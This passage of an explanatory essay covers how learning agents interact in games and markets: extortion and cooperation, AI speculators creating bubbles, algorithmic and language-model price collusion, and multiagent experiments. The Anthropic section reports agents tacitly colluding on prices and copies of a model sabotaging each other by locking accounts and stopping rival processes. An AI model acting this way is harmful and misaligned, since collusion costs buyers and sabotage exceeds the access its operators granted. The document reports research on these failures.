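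Cooperation collapsed into mutual defection when Weis and colleagues told the agents at the start who their opponent was. It also collapsed when they trained the agents only against each other. Both changes remove the need to identify an opponent during play. Weis and colleagues argue that this need starts the process that leads to cooperation, and they tested that process one stage at a time.

In the first stage of training, an agent played only against the fixed strategies. It learned to recognise an opponent from its moves and shift towards the best response within the same game. It did this by in-context learning, meaning that its behaviour changed with the record of play while its parameters stayed the same.

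Next they froze this agent and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort it. Suppose, with the payoffs used earlier, where cooperating costs 0.5 and gives the partner 1, that an extorter uses a reactive strategy. It never cooperates after its partner defects and cooperates 80 per cent of the time after its partner cooperates. A partner that always defects earns nothing, while one that always cooperates earns 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 and the extorter earns 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Whatever the partner does, the extorter earns twice as much in the long run. Extorting an agent that adapts to its opponent is worthwhile because that agent will give in.

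Finally, they trained two extorters against each other, and both became more cooperative, within games and from one update to the next. The threshold from the earlier section on the repeated dilemma helps to explain why. Two of the reactive extorters just described would soon stop cooperating and earn nothing. But each has a reciprocity of 0.8, above the threshold of 0.5, so the other loses 0.5 with every extra act of cooperation and gets back 0.8. Each therefore gains by cooperating a little more, an incentive that two agents that always defect don't have.

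In the full experiment all this happens at once. Training against fixed strategies keeps the agents adaptable, which makes them open to extortion, and the pressure they put on each other then moves both towards cooperation. An agent that already knows its opponent doesn't need to adapt during the game, so the opponent can't shape how it adapts. One of the two comparisons is confounded, because agents trained only against each other under the new method also missed an initial round of training on games between random strategies. The staged experiments are therefore better evidence for the mechanism.

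These agents look ahead only within a game. They learn that a move will change what the other agent does later in that game, but they do not forecast how the other's parameters will change between games. That makes them closer than LOLA to the selfish learners that reached cooperation without foresight in large populations. Cooperation depended on variety in both cases. In the large populations, variety came from unequal learning rates or random encounters, and here it came from a mixture of opponents.

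### Speculators and trend followers

In financial markets, the predictable agents are trend followers, who buy after a price has risen and sell after it has fallen. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied how a few well-informed speculators use AI to trade against them. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes their comparison of algorithms that only react to past results with algorithms that also plan by anticipating how present trades will affect later conditions.

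In the simulations, when an asset's true value rises, the planning algorithms buy enough to push the price well above that value. Trend followers then buy too. The planning algorithms sell at the inflated price, and the price falls back to the true value. The reactive algorithms do not produce this pattern.

A simplified example shows why the strategy needs strong trend-following. An asset is worth 100, and each unit bought or sold moves the price by 1. Speculators buy 2 units at 102, which they would not do if they considered only the first day. The next day, trend followers buy 1.5 units for every 1 that the price rose, which makes 3, while the speculators sell their 2. The price ends at 103 and the speculators gain 2. When the price returns to 100, the trend followers have lost 9, and the traders who sold to them and to the speculators have gained the other 7. If trend followers bought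 only half a unit for every 1 that the price rose, the speculators would have to sell at 101 and would lose 2.

The plan works only if several speculators act together, and *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) identifies two obstacles to this. Once the price is far above the true value, each speculator wants to sell before the others. And if no large bubble forms, the others can do little to punish a speculator who abandons the plan. The algorithms overcame both obstacles without communicating, by learning to change how they traded after certain price movements. When trend-following was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles and made the market more fragile.

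Goldstein considers the results credible for real markets because an algorithm, unlike a person in an experiment, has no awareness of being in a laboratory. This argument covers only the speculators. Their strategy depends on other investors continuing to follow trends, and real trend followers who kept losing money might change their rule or run out of funds. The simulations show that planning algorithms can learn to exploit trend followers, but not how often this happens in real markets.

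### Common interests, conflict and crowds

Whether foresight helps the others depends first on what the forward-looking agent wants from them. In the stag hunt both players prefer the same outcome, so a shaper that brings it about helps its partner. In matching pennies one player's gain is always the other's loss. The duopoly lies between these cases. The leader gains 2 and its rival loses 7, but buyers pay 3 instead of 4 and get 9 units instead of 8. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, rises by 8.5. The firms together lose 5, so the net gain to firms and buyers is 3.5.

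Foresight does not always help agents with common interests. Stag hunters with perfect foresight abandoned stag because each expected the others to do so. Adding a second forward-looking agent can help or hurt. It led extorters in the prisoner's dilemma to cooperate, cost both LOLA firms money, and made possible a scheme that requires speculators to act together.

All these agents have enough influence to change what the others respond to. In a two-player stag hunt, with payoffs of 2 for hare and 3 for joint stag hunting, a forward-looking hunter can switch to stag, lose 2 in one round, and earn 1 more in every later round once a myopic partner follows. Among 100 hunters paired at random, one hunter's switch raises the share hunting stag by only one percentage point, far short of the two thirds needed for the others to follow. The hunter therefore loses 2 in every round, although everyone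 would be better off if they all hunted stag.

How much a participant gains by looking ahead depends on how far it can change its own output, as well as on the number of other agents. In the market where price is 12 minus total output, a firm with nine myopic rivals produces 1.09 units in equilibrium and earns 1.19, as does each rival. If it produces 6 units instead and the others gradually adjust, they settle at 0.6 units each and it earns 3.6, three times as much as before. Six units is more than five times its equilibrium output and half of what the whole market could absorb at a price of zero, so a firm that can make only 1.09 units gains nothing from knowing how its rivals adjust.

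A small agent can still gain by influencing others if behaviour spreads from one player to the next, as in Ellison's model. Otherwise it can gain only by predicting what others will do, like the driver who knew when everyone else would switch roads.

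## Pricing software and language-model agents

The leader in the duopoly could plan ahead because it knew its rival's update rule. A firm whose competitor uses pricing software may be in a similar position, because a program keeps applying the same rule until someone changes it.

In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay tracked the prices of allergy medicines at the five largest online retailers in that market. Two retailers could change a price within an hour, one did so daily, and two did so early on Sunday mornings. The fastest retailers reacted quickly when slower ones changed their prices, as they would if their software followed a pre-set rule. Such a rule can be entirely myopic and still discourage competition. A retailer that changes its prices only on Sundays gains little from a cut if a faster rival will undercut it within the hour.

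### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices can stay high even if no program punishes a rival for cutting them. Quanta Magazine drew attention to the proof in an October 2025 article, *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*. In its model, two sellers with no costs each name a price between 0 and 1, and a buyer takes the cheaper offer. If prices move in steps of 0.01, no equilibrium price is above 0.02, because each seller would undercut anything higher.

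Suppose seller 1 uses a program that minimises regret, while seller 2 picks a price at random each round. A price of p then wins seller 1 the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 0.5, so seller 1 learns to charge 0.5 and earns 0.25 per round. Seller 2 makes a sale whenever its price is below 0.5, and earns 0.125 per round on average. The buyer pays 0.375 on average, even though seller 2 never reacts to seller 1's prices and so can't threaten seller 1.

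Seller 2 can do better by choosing its random prices more carefully. Suppose the chance that its price exceeds p is c/p, for every p between c and 1. Seller 1 then earns c at any price in that range, and a tiny adjustment by seller 2 is enough to make a price just below 1 the best choice. Seller 2 undercuts that price in most rounds and earns

∫ p × (c/p²) dp = c ln(1/c)

where the integral runs from c to 1. This is highest at c = 1/e, where both sellers earn about 0.37 and the buyer pays 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found essentially the same values numerically.

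Seller 2's regret is large because seller 1 charged almost 1 in every round, and always charging slightly less would have earned seller 2 nearly 1 per round if those prices had stayed the same. But seller 1 would have responded by cutting its prices. Like the duopoly leader, seller 2 gains by committing itself.

The result holds for any regret-minimising program and any policy of seller 2 that earns at least as much as uniformly random pricing. Across all these cases, the proof guarantees an average price of only about 1 per cent of the maximum. The 74 per cent figure requires seller 2 to choose its probabilities well.

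Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices fall to the competitive level if both sellers use a standard regret-minimising rule such as multiplicative weights. Low regret alone does not ensure this, because some coarse correlated equilibria have high prices. But prices always end up competitive if both sellers meet the stricter condition of no swap regret, which means that neither could have gained by replacing every use of one action with another.

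Jason Hartline, who proved a version of that result with two students, told Quanta Magazine that regulators should allow only programs without swap regret. His group has a method of checking for swap regret without seeing the code. The rule would exclude seller 2 in the example above. Aaron Roth, who co-wrote the proof about threats, objects that a seller can have regret just by being "kind of dumb", which has not been illegal. They also disagree about whether the example is collusion. Hartline thinks it isn't, because collusion requires more than one participant.

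### Learned punishment and learning mistakes

Better-known experiments by Calvano and colleagues (2020) produced high prices in a different way, using Q-learning. In Q-learning, a program estimates the long-run value of each price after each recent combination of prices. When one program cut its price, the other learned to cut too, and both then slowly returned to the higher price. These programs are not myopic within the game, because their estimates include the later cost of retaliation.

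*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) distinguishes this kind of learned tit-for-tat from high prices that result from statistical mistakes. For example, two identical programs without randomness try the same prices at the same time, so neither learns how much it would gain by undercutting the other.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired seven standard learning programs in a market where the cheaper seller takes every customer. After ten million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings that did not include a program called UCB had reached competitive prices. UCB favours prices whose profits are high or still uncertain, and two copies of it kept prices 93 per cent of the way from cost to the maximum. PPO, a reinforcement learning method that aims at cumulative reward, mostly ended with competitive prices. Valuing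 future profit is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for high prices.

When neither program used its rival's prices to work out what other choices would have earned, prices took a median of about 600,000 rounds to reach the competitive level, or 68 years at one price change per hour. A proof that prices eventually become competitive may therefore be of little use in predicting what customers pay. It is also unclear how many sellers use these programs. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that most experiments on algorithmic collusion use Q-learning, without evidence that sellers widely use it to set prices.

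### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024). According to the summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), margins rose in local two-station markets after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software had only helped stations follow demand or costs more closely, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too. This suggests that the rise depended at least partly on how the programs affected each other.

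Higher margins in markets where both stations adopted pricing software do not show that the programs learned to collude. The programs could have raised margins by learning to punish price cuts, by following pre-set rules for matching rivals, or by failing to learn that undercutting was profitable. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to inspect the programs or see how they respond to a deliberate price cut. Stations also chose whether to adopt the software, so these markets may have differed from the rest in other ways.

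### What a language model sees

When a language model sets prices, its behaviour depends on its instructions, the record of play it receives, and any notes it keeps from earlier rounds, rather than on an explicit update rule. Bichler and colleagues found that these factors can determine whether the model resembles a myopic agent.

In one arrangement, the model received both sellers' past prices and set a new price every round. Two such agents kept prices high, leaving buyers with 15 per cent of the total gains from trade. In another, the model received only a summary of its own results every 25 or 50 rounds and returned a probability for each possible price. With two of these agents, prices soon approached competitive levels, and buyers received 95 per cent of the gains.

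The myopic model describes the agents with summaries well. Bichler and colleagues imitated these agents with a simple rule that does not forecast the rival's behaviour. The rule favours recently profitable prices, is cautious about prices above the one it has been using most, and changes its probabilities gradually. In the version that updated every 25 rounds, the rule's final prices differed from the language model's by 0.020 on average, compared with at least 0.033 for every other rule they tried.

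Agents that saw the full record sometimes rejected a price cut that would have immediately raised their profit, writing in their notes that it could lead the rival to charge less later. These notes may not reflect what produced the decision, but a myopic agent would not have refused a profitable cut.

In a market where the higher-priced seller keeps some customers, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature of the setup at a time to see which ones mattered. Hiding the rival's price or summarising the history cut the excess over the competitive price roughly in half. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price had little effect. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because individual runs varied widely and there were only five for each change.

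An agent that sees the full record can also lead a simple program towards higher prices. In a single run, a language model played against a program that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it after a round without one. The language model matched the program's price from the third round onwards. Because a tie split the customers, the program then made a sale every round and kept raising its price, and both reached the maximum in round 21. Other opponents were harder to lead. One learning program that used its rival's prices kept its own price a step or two below the language model's and took 71 per cent of the profit over 300 rounds.

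### Markets with several models

Lee compared Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash as sellers, using the cheapest version from each provider with as little reasoning as the settings allowed. Each market had four firms and lasted 200 rounds, and Lee ran every combination 20 times. The prompt asked for the highest long-run profit and did not mention rivals' strategies. Each agent saw the last 20 rounds and two short notes it had written in the previous round.

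Each unit costs 1 to produce. The margin, price minus cost, is 0.33 in the one-round equilibrium and 1.05 for a monopoly. In the table, a profit score of 0 corresponds to the equilibrium profit and 1 to the monopoly profit.

| Model | Margin, four firms with the same model | Profit score, same model | Runs that settled | Margin, one firm per model | Profit score, one firm per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
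| Claude | 0.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Gemini | 1.29 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek | 0.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| GPT | 1.62 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 | 0.36 | −0.29 |

GPT's score is low in its own market because prices in most runs drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Markets with one firm per model settled in only 5 of 20 runs.

In markets where two models each ran two firms, the model that set higher prices often earned less. Gemini always opened at 3.00, which tended to keep prices high across the market, but Claude and DeepSeek charged slightly less than Gemini and earned more. DeepSeek did best in these pairings, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Lee states that the same order holds when all four models compete, but Claude is ahead of DeepSeek in the figures for that case.

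These high prices come more from inertia than from punishment. After round 30, Gemini lowered its price only 22 per cent of the time after a rival newly undercut it, and Claude only 18 per cent. If all four firms charge the monopoly price, one that cuts its price to 1.50 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 in that round. Agents that don't make this cut might be protecting future profits, or they might have stopped looking for a more profitable price.

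In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the second explanation is more likely. All the firms kept their prices at 3.00, far above the monopoly price, and each earned about 0.03 per round. By Lee's demand formula, a firm that cut its price to 2.00 would have earned 0.49 in that round. Neither a myopic agent nor a far-sighted one should have stayed at 3.00, but the agents described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

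The ranking of models is unlikely to last, since providers replace them every few months. In markets with two Gemini and two GPT firms, the average profit score was 0.05 in the first ten runs and 0.65 in ten more runs the next day. Lee can't rule out that a provider changed a model in between.

*Machine Spirits* (2026) also found variable results when six different models traded together in a simulated asset market. Price bubbles formed in some runs but not in others, although only the random seed had changed. With one exception, markets in which all agents used the same model either always produced bubbles or never did.

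### Cooperation in a Cournot game

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested Gemini Pro in two games with known payoff formulas. In one, a version of Cournot's market, two agents choose quantities x₁ and x₂, and agent 1 earns x₁(15 − x₁ − x₂). At the Nash equilibrium, each produces 5 and earns 25. If each produces 3.75, each earns 28.1.

Both agents began with a quantity of 5. The first agent reduced its quantity to 4 in round 2 and to 3.75 in round 3. The second cut its quantity to 4 in round 4, and by round 5 both produced 3.75. Yao and colleagues also made the second agent suddenly produce 5.625. The first responded with 5, slightly more than the 4.69 that would have maximised its immediate profit, and returned to 3.75 after the second reduced its output.

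Yao and colleagues model this reasoning as if agent i were maximising

πᵢ + θ Σⱼ πⱼ − (γ/2) Σⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

Here πᵢ is the agent's own payoff and the πⱼ are its estimates of the others' payoffs. The weight θ measures concern for the group, and γ measures dislike of unequal actions. The agent plays a best response when both are zero, and aims for the social optimum when θ is 1 and the agents are identical. In the model, θ falls when another agent takes more than its cooperative share, when few rounds remain, and when the agent can't see what each of the others did.

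The formula describes the observed play well, but it is weak as a test. Yao and colleagues calculate each round's weights from the agent's action in that round, so the formula can fit many different actions. They also derived the rules for changing the weights from the same experiments and the agents' written reasoning.

The prompt also had a large effect. Agents prompted to maximise only their current-round payoff played best responses and converged to the Nash equilibrium. In the other game, agents bid for shares of a network's capacity. In the prompt for cooperative play, they were told that everyone would gain if all bids fell together, and were advised to signal with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. The agents carried out this plan well, but the experiment can't show that they would have devised it themselves.

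With more than two agents, cooperation depended on seeing each agent's action. When agents saw only the total, they behaved erratically, even though the total was all they needed to calculate their own payoffs. A myopic agent in a large population needs only such a total, but an agent that reciprocates must know who has cooperated.

### A theorem about agents that learn to predict

Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, asks when agents like these would reach equilibrium without special training. In the model, each agent has a list of strategies its opponents might be using and updates the probability of each as the game goes on. It then draws one strategy from the list according to those probabilities and plays a best response to it, taking future rounds into account.

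An agent that draws a single possible strategy and responds to it can choose poorly while several remain plausible. As evidence accumulates, the agent usually draws the true strategy or one that calls for the same response. Kang proves that play then comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game, and stays close.

Yao and colleagues' results don't contradict this, because cooperation can be an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated games Kang studies. The theorem doesn't establish which equilibrium agents will reach. For myopic agents, which predict only the next action and respond to it, Kang proves convergence to an equilibrium of the one-round game.

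The main result depends on strong assumptions. Each agent's finite list of possible strategies must include the ones its opponents actually use, and play must provide enough evidence to identify those strategies or their equivalents. This is demanding when the opponents are also learning, because an opponent's strategy then includes how it will revise its beliefs about the agent. All agents must reason in the required way, and the theorem excludes some games without a pure equilibrium, such as rock-paper-scissors. These conditions explain why the theorem does not contradict the impossibility results of Foster and Young and of Hart and Mas-Colell.

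Kang's experiments used Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, playing against copies of itself. The procedure asked the model to choose its opponent's strategy from a fixed list, then simulated possible responses and selected the best one. Kang reports that the results match the theory, but the experiments tested a model inside this procedure, and a model given an ordinary prompt may not follow the same steps.

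### Identical agents that act at once

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with several versions of its Claude models. In one pricing game, three to eight agents each tried to maximise their own profit. They agreed on minimum prices by round 3 when they had a private channel. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list.

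Agents running on the same model often make the same choice at the same time. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, all the agents chose the same strategy and defected together. In another experiment, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity. Each tried to get its own jobs through by sending requests as often as 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 jobs from 2.4 million requests.

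Copies of one model that receive the same information at the same time may lack inertia and all switch at once, like the drivers who all change roads on the same day. Anthropic expects agents to vary more outside the laboratory, where they will have different histories and run on different models.

Another experiment gave three copies of a model conflicting instructions to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. None knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents began sabotaging one another, for example by locking accounts or stopping rival processes. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of the 120 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, which Anthropic attributes partly to those models' failure to consider the other agents' goals. But more capable agents were not always more cooperative,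 since some often locked the others out before making peace.

### Training on tasks that do not react

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that such failures follow from how developers build AI. Developers train models on fixed collections of text, then with frozen reward models, and measure progress on fixed tests. None of these changes in response to what the model does. After release, people, institutions and other programs adapt to the model, so it faces conditions that its training data could not contain.

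Trivedi and colleagues in effect extend the criticism of naive learners to the whole development process. They call optimisation against a fixed world "self-undermining" because the more aggressively a system exploits a pattern, the more reason others have to change it. In their imagined example, booking programs reserve tables they may not need and restaurants respond by overbooking. Every program does its job, yet tables stand empty while hundreds of people can't get a meal. A more capable system might only speed this up. They therefore want developers to train and test systems among others that adapt.

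The flooded job queue resembles their example, but other experiments count against a strong version of the argument. Language models can respond to an opponent's reactions during a game even if much of their training used fixed material. The pricing agents with full records did so, as did the agents in the Cournot game. Weis and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate when they trained with some opponents that learned and others that were fixed, so training among adaptive agents can work, at least in a simple game.

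The results of such training also depend on whose interests it includes. Sellers that learn to anticipate one another may keep prices high at their customers' expense. Trivedi and colleagues define cooperation as the process by which a society selects beneficial outcomes, and that process can include competition. They would not call such pricing cooperation. By that standard, a training environment for pricing agents would have to count buyers' losses as well as sellers' earnings.
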